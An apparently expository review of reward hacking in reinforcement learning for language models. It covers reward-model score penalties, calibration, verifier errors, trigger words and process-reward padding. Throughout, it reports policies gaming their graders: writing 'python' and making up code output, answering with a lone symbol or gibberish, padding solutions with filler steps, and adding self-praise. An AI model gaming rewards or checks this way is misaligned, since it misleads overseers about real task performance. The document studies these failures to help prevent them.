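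When ArmoRM stood in for the true reward, reward models with the penalty agreed with it better than ordinary ones did, both on familiar data and on new prompts with answers from new models. A loss that stops widening the gap between scores beyond a fixed margin sometimes beat the ordinary loss on answers from new models, while a loss that widens the gap more aggressively was consistently less accurate. Both findings fit the idea that letting the gap grow without limit is harmful. But a loss that ignored the size of the scores altogether did worse everywhere, so the size also carries useful information.

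Hong and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with each kind of reward model. The proxy reward rose in both runs, but the true reward kept rising only with the penalty; with the ordinary reward model, it stagnated in the second half of training.

At 8 billion parameters, the strongest penalty left the reward model's overall accuracy at about 70% on RM-Bench, a benchmark that sorts answer pairs by difficulty. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard pairs and fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy ones. A policy trained with a reward model that had a weaker penalty reached a win rate of 9.02% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 8.41% for the ordinary reward model, and its answers were 39% shorter. The paper reports this gain of 0.6 percentage points as a "7% increase in win rate", which is a relative figure. The ordinary reward model here was another team's published version, so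 differences in training may explain part of the result.

*BaseReward* (2025), which develops a multimodal reward model, tested a similar penalty that pulls the scores of chosen and rejected answers towards zero. Its default recipe leaves this penalty out, so the benefit may not carry over to other kinds of reward model.

### Checking which way each answer should move

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model as it is and adjust the policy update. They assume that reward hacking often comes from advantages with the wrong sign, like those of the correct answers in the example. For each answer, they calculate how far the weight vector *w* would have to move before the sign of the advantage flips:

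$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}$$

Here *A*<sub>j</sub> is the answer's score minus the group mean, and *h̄* is the group's average hidden state. Since *A*<sub>j</sub> equals *w* · (*h*<sub>j</sub> − *h̄*), the formula simplifies to the length of *w* times the absolute cosine of the angle between *w* and *h*<sub>j</sub> − *h̄*. A large score that comes only from a long hidden state therefore doesn't make an answer look reliable.

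The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ<sub>j</sub>, where the developer sets ε by choosing what share of the batch should have a Δ<sub>j</sub> below it. This gives fragile answers less weight and the most fragile ones a negative weight, which reverses their update. The method doesn't cap advantages, so a very large one can remain very large even after being halved. On summarisation and instruction-following tasks, Ono and colleagues report that the method achieves higher win rates than competing methods in most settings, as judged by a separate reward model that stands in for human preferences.

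### Errors among the highest-scored answers

Errors at the top of the ranking matter even when no score is extreme. In an appendix, Shum and colleagues argue that if the highest-scored attempt in a group is a failure, it dominates the update. This is true of the score of 10, but ranking first is not enough to make a failure dominate. If the failure scores 0.90 and seven other attempts score 0.89, it contributes barely more than an eighth of the update before centring. Best-of-n selection measures how often the top attempt is wrong, but not how far its score exceeds the others.

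Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, make a more precise argument about long training. With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that maximises the penalised reward is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π<sub>0</sub> is the starting policy. Measure an answer's true quality by the share of the starting policy's answers that it beats, a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the proxy uses the same range of scores equally often but may give them to the wrong answers. Then every such proxy moves the policy equally far from its start, as measured by KL divergence, and the policy's win rate against the starting policy is

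$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

Here *q*(*u*) is the true quality of the answers that the proxy scores at *u*. The exponential concentrates the policy on high scores. When β is 0.1, 63% of the policy's answers come from the top tenth of the scores and 0.7% come from the bottom half.

The table applies this formula to a correct proxy and to proxies that reverse the order of the answers within the better half or the worse half. A lower β lets the policy move further.

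| β | Correct proxy | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65.7% | 59.7% | 63.4% |
| 0.2 | 80.7% | 63.2% | 79.2% |
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 59.5% | 89.8% |
| 0.02 | 98.0% | 52.0% | 98.0% |

When the better half is reversed, the win rate rises at first and then falls as the policy moves further, as is typical of reward hacking. Errors in the worse half soon stop mattering. The calculation describes the ideal end point of training, which a real run may never reach. It also assumes that equally good answers get equal scores and that there are no outliers like the 10.

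Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, lists of yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. GPT-4.1 wrote the first rubrics from the prompts alone, then refined them by comparing two answers and adding criteria that distinguish one from the other. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most diverse set of answers came from several strong models.

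The table shows how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's own preferences on pairs of better and weaker answers, and the win rates of the trained policies against Qwen3-8B. All figures are in per cent.

| Rubrics | Agreement, better answers | Agreement, weaker answers | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt only | 40.3 | 66.2 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| One good pair | 42.2 | 67.9 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
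| One great pair | 45.8 | 66.7 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2 | 68.9 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9 | 69.8 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

Agreement below 50% here isn't worse than guessing, because ties counted as errors. In the most informative comparison, using one great pair instead of one good pair made the rubrics better at judging strong answers and slightly worse at judging weak ones, and it produced the better policy in both fields. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because the best policies came from rubrics with slightly lower agreement on the better answers.

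GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the policies, so the win rates partly reflect its preferences. But on HealthBench, whose criteria come from experts, the score also rose from 0.300 with the first rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones. In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. The refined rubrics delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

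### Does calibration remove bias from the gradient?

Extreme probabilities are harmful when they are wrong, which makes calibration look like the natural remedy. Shum and colleagues offer a formal argument for it. Let *c* be 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, and let *r* be the reward model's probability of success. If the scores are calibrated, they conclude that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[c\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

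The average update would then be the same as with perfect labels. But calibration doesn't guarantee this. It makes *r* correct on average over all attempts with the same score, and those attempts can have very different gradients. The difference between the two sides is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Cov}(c,\,\nabla\log\pi(y) \mid r)\big]$$

This covariance is zero if *r* is the true probability of success for each individual attempt, which is a much stronger condition than calibration.

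If a policy succeeds half the time and every attempt scores 0.5, the reward is perfectly calibrated but its expected gradient is zero. The left side of the first equation is 0.5 times the average of ∇log π, and that average is zero. The right side, the gradient of the policy's true success rate, is usually not zero. The earlier two-prompt example had the same problem.

The appendix also states that poor calibration always makes the gradient noisier. It splits the gradient *g* into a calibrated part *g*\* and an error part *e*, so that the variance is

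$$\text{Var}(g) = \text{Var}(g^*) + \text{Var}(e) + 2\,\text{Cov}(g^*, e)$$

Shum and colleagues conclude from this that Var(*g*) is never smaller than Var(*g*\*), but it can be smaller when the covariance is negative. Suppose a reward model gives 0.4 to attempts that succeed 80% of the time and 0.2 to those that succeed 40% of the time. Every gradient term is then half what it would be with calibrated scores, so the variance is a quarter as large. The signal is also halved, so training gains nothing from the lower variance.

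Shum and colleagues suggest that the analysis extends easily to algorithms with group normalisation. But normalisation cancels any uniform change of scale, such as the halving above, so calibration errors affect the advantages only if they change the relative distances between scores. For example, scores of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30 give advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. If an overconfident judge gives 0.99, 0.90 and 0.05 instead, the order stays the same but the advantages become +0.81, +0.60 and −1.41. Training now reinforces the middle answer, which had zero advantage under the original scores.

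### What calibration is good for

Calibration limits how often a judge is confidently wrong. If its scores are calibrated, only about 1% of the answers it scores at 0.99 are incorrect. That 1% is an average over all prompts, so the errors may be concentrated on a few hard ones.

Calibration also makes the size of a score meaningful, which matters when the trainer doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, sets one acceptance threshold for all prompts, or adds the score to another reward such as a test result. Raw Bradley-Terry scores are unsuitable for these uses. When *Calibrated Decision Rewards* converted a widely used reward model's scores directly into probabilities, the probabilities came to 0.90 where the true success rate was 0.47.

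Developers need a measure that doesn't favor a constant guess, such as the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average of (*r* − *c*)², where *r* is the judge's score and *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If half the answers are correct, a judge that scores every answer 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25. A judge that gives 0.9 to half the answers, 90% of which are correct, and 0.1 to the rest, 10% of which are correct, has a Brier score of 0.09. Both judges have a calibration error of zero, so that measure can't distinguish them.

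### Training with a calibrated judge

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* compared Qwen3-1.7B policies trained on four different rewards with the untrained model. Training ran for 100 steps on 5,584 mathematics problems, with eight answers per prompt. Two of the rewards came from the judges described earlier, one with a specially trained output layer and one that uses next-token probabilities. Neither judge saw the answer key.

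The researchers calibrated both judges in the same way. They asked each question with the options in both orders, averaged the two probabilities into *p*, and adjusted the result:

$$r = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(p) + b\big), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The parameters *a* and *b* were fitted once, on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. The fit lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.92 for the next-token judge but only to 0.985 for the trained layer.

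These are the results in per cent. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any of four attempts was correct.

| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500, any of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 85.2 |
| Random | 72.8 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 85.8 |
| Next-token judge | 75.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 88.4 |
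| Trained-layer judge | 76.8 | 16.5 | 10.8 | 88.4 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 14.4 | 13.1 | 89.2 |

The trained-layer judge beat random rewards by 4.0 points on MATH-500, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 6.1, so most of its gain came from information in the reward. It finished 0.1 points behind the answer key, with an interval from 1.75 points behind to 1.5 ahead. The policy's answers grew from 837 to about 1,050 tokens with the judge, but they grew about as much with the answer key, so the extra length isn't evidence of reward hacking.

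The experiment shows that a good judge can replace an answer key on these problems, but it doesn't isolate the effect of calibration, because the trained-layer judge also ranked answers better. In groups with one correct answer out of eight, it ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the next-token judge. Isolating the effect of calibration would require comparing policies trained with the same judge before and after the adjustment.

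The judge did less well when training used only 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. In this setup, the reward also gave wrong answers partial credit for the steps before their first error. After 50 training steps, the policy reached 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for one trained with the answer key on the same problems. Each result comes from one run, so the difference could be due to chance.

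The paper attributes the poor result to the judge's overconfidence. On average, the judge gave answers a 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Correct answers got an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than between 1 and 0. However, roughly half of that 0.41 came from the deliberate partial credit. The judge's AUC was also lower than in the main experiment (0.89 instead of 0.956), so poorer ranking may have contributed.

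The proposed remedy is to refit *a* and *b* on about 100 labelled hard answers. On programming problems, only 74% of the answers that the judge had scored above 0.9 were correct. Refitting on 100 labels lowered the calibration error on these problems from 0.142 to 0.090. When *a* is positive, the adjustment keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't correct the ranking.

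## Consistent grading errors and the habits they teach

Recalibration doesn't help when a judge consistently overrates answers with a particular feature. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case in ChatGPT. One reward was meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. During training, the words became more common by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only to answers with it.

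Putting goblins into unrelated answers is an example of irrational behaviour. It does nothing for the task, or harms it, but persists because it increases the proxy reward. It is therefore irrational only by the standard of the task.

### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

The chance of a random grading error depends only on whether the answer is right. If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers at random, the policy cannot change those odds by wording its answers differently, so the false positive rate stays at 20% throughout training.

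A systematic error depends on what the answer contains. Suppose a verifier accepts every answer that contains the word "python", and 2% of the policy's wrong answers contain it, so the false positive rate is 2%. Each of those answers gets a positive advantage whenever others in its group fail, so the word can become more common. If it ends up in every answer, the false positive rate is 100%, although the verifier hasn't changed. A policy can also learn to avoid systematic false negatives, which lowers the error rate.

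### Five kinds of error in decimal arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both types on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can calculate the true answer, so they could build errors into the verifier and still measure true accuracy. They trained two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with four answers to each question. The verifiers made five kinds of error:

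- random errors at a fixed rate;
- rejecting correct answers because of their format, depending on whether they contained the code that opens a displayed formula;
- rejecting correct answers written in English;
- accepting near-misses, wrong answers within a set percentage of the true value;
- accepting any answer that contained a chosen word.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 new questions. The results for English were reported only as training curves.

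| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula code | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without the formula code | 85.1 | 84.6 |
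| Accepts answers within 100% of the true value | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and format-based rejections mostly delayed learning. But OLMo finished well below its clean run in two of these cases, so 500 steps may have been too few for it to catch up.

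The verifier that rejected English started with a false negative rate close to 100%, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify the text. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. A policy can't avoid every false negative this way. If a verifier rejects all answers to one kind of question, the policy gets no signal from those questions.

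Rewarding near-misses pushed the false positive rate to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then got the same reward, so progress stalled. Much of the gain before that point may have come from less random sampling. Untrained Qwen already reaches 53.3% at a lower sampling temperature, which favours its most likely tokens.

The two trigger words had very different effects. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. With "python", they learned the behaviour that usually comes with the word. They wrote Python code and, because they couldn't run it, made up its output instead of working through the sum. One such answer gave −33.054 for the sum above, whose true value is 79.637.

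These outcomes were similar across three repeated runs and two other training algorithms. A shorter experiment with OLMo3-32B also produced delays, plateaus and a collapse for the same kinds of error.

### Conditional advantage and how common the trigger is

To explain why one word stalls training and another ruins it, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

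*S*<sub>t</sub> is the set of sampled answers that contain the trigger, and *A*\* is the advantage a perfect verifier would give. In a group of eight answers with four correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has −1. If the trigger occurs in two correct answers and one wrong one, *C* is +0.33. If it occurs in one correct answer and three wrong ones, *C* is −0.5.

They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Every phrase occurred in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the runs show the pattern:

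| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The first two phrases appear in correct worked solutions. The policy used them more and more while still doing arithmetic, until the verifier accepted nearly everything and learning stalled. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common. The policy learned to answer correctly without it, so the verifier's error had little effect.

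The same grading rule can ruin one policy without harming another. A policy that never produces a trigger can't learn to exploit it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, and it learned as if the verifier had no error. But near-misses usually made this model collapse, while they only stalled the two main models.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern with language-model judges. They trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature. On instruction-following prompts, the policy began exploiting a bonus for certain words at step 116, one for a set format at step 301 and one for self-praise at step 478. Exploitation occurred in six of the eight settings. The more a feature correlated with success early in training, the sooner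 exploitation began. This held in all six settings, though six is a small number.

A habit discovered late was still harmful. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus for self-praise, and 36.1 after training with one.

### Fewer errors can do more harm

Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of near-misses the verifier accepted, keeping only those above the true value or only those below it. Although this verifier makes strictly fewer errors than the original, it produced worse policies, especially with OLMo.

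One likely reason is where the true answer lies in the accepted range. If the verifier accepts anything within 10% of the truth, a policy whose answers vary passes most often when they centre on the truth. If it accepts only answers from 0% to 10% too high, it accepts fewer wrong answers but rewards consistent overestimation, because the safest target is 5% too high and a policy centred on the truth has about half of its inexact answers rejected for being too low.

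### Weak test suites that did little damage

All these errors were artificial. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the errors of a real test suite and found much less harm. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them all. An extended version adds about 100 tests per problem. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses, then trained pairs of policies that differed only in which tests supplied the reward. The three models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

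After 400 steps, the Qwen policy trained on the weak tests had collected 8.37 points more training reward than its counterpart. On new problems, scored with the extra tests, it was only 0.20 points behind. The upper limit of the confidence interval for this gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. Among the programs that passed the weak tests, the share that failed the extra ones hardly changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. This share was also flat for Llama, and it fell for DeepSeek.

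The models made the same characteristic mistakes before training, and on the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different from one another. This suggests that the weak tests rewarded existing mistakes and did not teach the policies a new exploit. When right and wrong programs in a group both pass, they get the same advantage, so training does not directly favor either.

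This does not prove that weak tests are safe. Both Qwen policies gained only 1.6 to 2.9 points on new problems, so a loss of 0.75 would be a quarter to a half of the gain. Zhang again found no growth in false positives in runs of 800 steps, but a modest rise could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs. The extra tests are also imperfect. A full audit confirmed that 47.6% of Qwen's apparent false positives were actually wrong, and many of the rest came from faulty tests or inputs that broke the problem's rules.

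Two studies of coding agents had different results. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found that about a quarter of all passing patches were wrong. Training with added tests lowered the reward on the affected tasks by 13 points. But using the same tests to regrade patches from the policy trained without them lowered that policy's reward by about as much, so training with the better tests had hardly changed what the policy did.

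*Arctic-SWE* (2026) compared original and strengthened tests on the same 4,889 tasks. The policy trained on the strengthened tests scored 59.1 after 200 steps, while the policy trained on the original tests never scored above 55.5 through step 350. Training retires tasks that the policy appears to have mastered, and by step 250 it had retired 40.9% of tasks under the original tests, compared with 29.0% under the strengthened tests. False positives can therefore waste training by making unsolved tasks look finished, even if the policy never learns to cause these errors.

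### Why a trigger word spreads and a wrong program may not

The word "python" worked on every question, while a wrong program usually passes only the tests of its own problem. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, propose that this difference explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a policy gives the same wrong answer with equal probability on every prompt, and the verifier accepts a share *V* of all its answers to each prompt. Without division by the standard deviation, the wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − *V* on a prompt that accepts it and −*V* on a prompt that rejects it. If a share *u* of prompts accepts it, its average advantage is

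$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

If the grader accepts a type of wrong answer on 40% of prompts, training makes that answer more likely while the policy's pass rate is below 40%, and less likely once the pass rate is above that. If the grader accepts it on every prompt, training keeps making it more likely until the policy passes every time.

Li, Pandey and Chen tested the effect of consistent grading errors on a tiny model that multiplied single digits. The verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each of 64 problems, so its false positive rate was always the same. They varied only how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of what the verifier accepted. When each problem had its own wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5% and the model's accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share rose to 16.0%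 and accuracy reached 84.0%.

The ten runs with a shared wrong answer varied widely, and the average rise from 12.8% to 16.0% could be due to chance. But at three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own parameters, sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference. Other prompts therefore raise the share through the parameters that the prompts have in common.

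The formula also fits another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, in which the word "python" earned its false reward only some of the time. At 80%, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but started to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither policy exploited the word. Training favors an answer that passes half the time only until real attempts at the arithmetic pass more often. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses the true reward and doesn't depend on how often the word earns the false one.

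The comparison with Zhang's programs is less exact. A policy would hardly ever write one problem's wrong program in reply to another problem, so training on other prompts would do little to make that program less likely. Programs do share habits, such as ignoring empty inputs, and weak tests may catch a habit on one problem and miss it on the next. The two experiments also differ in task, model and room for improvement, so how widely an error is rewarded is a plausible but unproven explanation.

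Gupta and Joshi reach a compatible conclusion in their survey. They separate systematic errors that a policy can exploit from those it can't, and find plateaus and collapses mainly with exploitable errors. In one study, stock phrases easily fooled the judge, and 94% of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:". Errors that a policy can't exploit can still lower accuracy, which fell by 1.5 points when trainers replaced 10% of the correct reference answers with a model's own mistakes and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

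They list a theory of exploitable errors as the largest gap in the field. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, supply part of one, for a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Let *q* be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For the plain policy gradient, they prove that *q* grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 > 0$$

Here *s*<sub>G</sub>, *s*<sub>H</sub> and *s*<sub>N</sub> are the parameter directions that raise the log-probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers. The first term is positive if favouring correct answers over rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. The second term is never negative and increases with *q*, so a bad habit can reinforce itself. The directions change during training, so growth at one moment doesn't guarantee growth later.

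### More accurate verifiers that are easier to exploit

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a rule-based answer checker. In some runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected. On a fixed set of such answers, fine-tuning this second checker raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%.

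The fine-tuned checker did worse than the original in training. The policy's best average over six tests was 57.3% with the original checker, 55.6% with the fine-tuned one and 55.0% with rules alone. After about 450 steps with the fine-tuned checker, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's independent scores for the same policy fell, and accuracy eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish.

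Huang and colleagues then tested the checkers with wrong answers designed to fool them. Wrong answers that opened by claiming to be correct, or with a similar sentence, fooled the original checker 21.7% of the time and the fine-tuned one 35.0%. xVerify-3B-Ia, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, was both more accurate than these two and harder to fool, accepting at most about 1% of the main kinds of fake answer. In a training run, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

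The original checker also accepted 23.6% of answers that were only a symbol, yet the policy never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy wasn't strong enough to do so. A successful run is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe for a stronger policy or a longer run.

### What an average error rate can forecast

J predicts the direction of training only if the verifier's errors are random; if they are systematic, J describes only the policy's current answers. The earlier verifier that accepted the 2% of wrong answers containing "python" has a J of 0.98, while one that accepts half of all wrong answers at random has a J of 0.5. A developer comparing these values before training would choose the first verifier, but that kind of verifier left Qwen at 0.6% accuracy, while the random one brought it to 82.2%.

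J never turns negative in such a collapse, because the verifier still accepts every correct answer and J can fall only to zero. The equation of Rad and colleagues assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. Here, wrong answers with the trigger always pass and the others always fail, so the average acceptance rate for wrong answers does not show the habit that training reinforces.

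Average accuracy gives a rough forecast. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which judges that were right 81% of the time or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. Checks before training can also show where errors will occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from each untrained model and compared the results of the two test suites. For Qwen, the problems' ranking by false positives in this sample had a correlation of 0.80 with their ranking during training, but the sample didn't predict how much damage the errors would do.

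An exploit's initial frequency does not determine when it will take over. *SimHack* (2026) found that a policy that hacked its reward more often at the start could take longer to hack consistently, and that the same starting policy could behave very differently under different training recipes. A very rare exploit may never take hold. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), one policy gave the kinds of answers under study only five times in 76,800 samples, and exploitation never began.

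Moya and colleagues prove that the answers, verdicts and gradients from a training run would be exactly the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. Verifier errors therefore have to be found with independent labels, not the verifier's own records. If several wrong answers share a feature, adding it to wrong answers on other prompts shows how widely it gets them accepted. How widely the feature works can matter more than how many errors a repair removes. Li, Pandey and Chen found in multiplication experiments that two repairs that removed the same number of errors left policies up to 38 points apart in accuracy, and they recommend first fixing the mistakes that a model repeats across prompts.

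## Rewards concentrated on particular reasoning steps

A trigger word raises the reward for a whole answer. A process reward model scores an answer step by step, so a policy can also raise its reward by writing more of whatever kind of step scores well. Developers accept this risk because a single score for a long, incorrect solution penalizes the sound steps as much as the faulty one. Guo and colleagues listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts in developing DeepSeek-R1. Later experiments suggest that the method of combining step scores often does more damage than errors in the scores.

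### From step scores to a return

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the score of a step *z*<sub>t</sub> as the reward model's probability that the step is correct, given the question *x* and the solution so far:

$$q_t = P(z_t \text{ is correct} \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_t)$$

The labels for training such a model come from people or from further sampling. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write eight continuations from each step, and labels the step correct if any of them reaches the right answer. This label measures whether the solution can still succeed, not whether the step contributed anything, so a remark such as "Let's look at this carefully" after a sound beginning will usually count as correct.

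The trainer then turns the scores into a return, the total credit for a step. Since a step influences what comes after it, the return is usually the sum of the step's own reward and all later ones. Some trainers use the average or the minimum instead. The table compares the three methods on invented answers.

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive, correct step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
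| Three agreeable but useless steps | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two working steps | 0.95, 0.65 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| The same two steps and three restatements | 0.95, 0.65, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 4.45 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

The reward model scores the decisive step well above each useless one, but when step scores are summed, the three useless steps earn almost twice as much. Averaging ranks those two answers correctly, but padding a solution with safe restatements still raises its average from 0.80 to 0.89. An extra step can never raise the minimum score, but the policy can still earn a high minimum without solving anything, since an answer with only one safe remark, scored at 0.97, would rank above the decisive step.

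The textbook uses log *q*<sub>t</sub> as the reward. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an extra step can only lower the summed reward or leave it unchanged. This gives the policy an incentive to write as few steps as possible rather than to pad its answer.

### Filler steps, clipping and differencing

Gao and colleagues ran into the problem with summing step scores when they used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems. They gave a correct final answer a weight of 5 and the step scores a weight of 1. The answers grew longer and gained many short steps, some of which contained only a word or an emoji. In one answer, the real steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98 and the filler steps between 0.12 and 0.20, but there was so much filler that the scores added up to 146. At 0.15 each, 34 filler steps add 5.1 to the reward, which is more than a correct final answer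 adds.

In that answer, the reward model separated good steps from bad ones quite well. The problem came from adding up scores that are never negative. Gao and colleagues also appended nonsense steps to correct solutions, saw the total rise, and concluded that the reward model could not identify repetition as poor. But any positive score for the added steps would raise the total, so the test doesn't show poor separation.

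They proposed two fixes. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and cuts off anything above zero:

$$r_k = \min(q_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

Here clipping applies to each step rather than to the score of a whole answer. Most steps then get zero reward, poor steps get a negative reward, and filler can't raise the total. Differencing gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last gets zero because the final answer's reward already covers it. If four steps score 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, their rewards are 0.2, −0.1, 0.8 and 0. The rewards sum to 0.9 from the first step onward and 0.7 from the second, so the return for each step before the last equals that step's own score, however many steps follow.

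These are the results on MATH in per cent. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token.

| Reward | Greedy decoding | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Final answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Final answer and raw step scores, after one epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Final answer and clipped step scores | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Final answer and differenced step scores | 30.68 | 27.96 |
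| Final answer and step scores with both fixes | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The fixes prevented the collapse, but the best version beat the final-answer reward by only about one point. Normalising the step scores delayed the damage but did not prevent it. Accuracy was 29.66% after two epochs and fell to 12.36% after five.

The same behavior appeared outside mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques and received a process reward for resembling human ones. When the reward measured how many of the human points the critiques covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. With a more balanced measure and longer training, it repeated identical critiques, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

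A later design gives no extra reward for repeating steps. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) merges consecutive steps that have the same verdict into one unit and rewards the unit once. In a solution with the right final answer, correct units earn +*r* and incorrect ones −*r*. Merging makes the two kinds alternate, so the total always lies between −*r* and +*r*, however long the solution is. The paper's 7-billion-parameter model gained 6.67 points on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination after training on 1,070 problems, though this test has only 30 questions.

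### Crediting an answer with its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the minimum in a method called PURE. They multiply each step score by a weight before adding the scores up:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

With a small *T* (0.1 in the paper), nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the sum is close to the minimum and the rest of the training code can stay the same. Each step up to and including the worst one gets a return of about the lowest score, and later steps get about zero.

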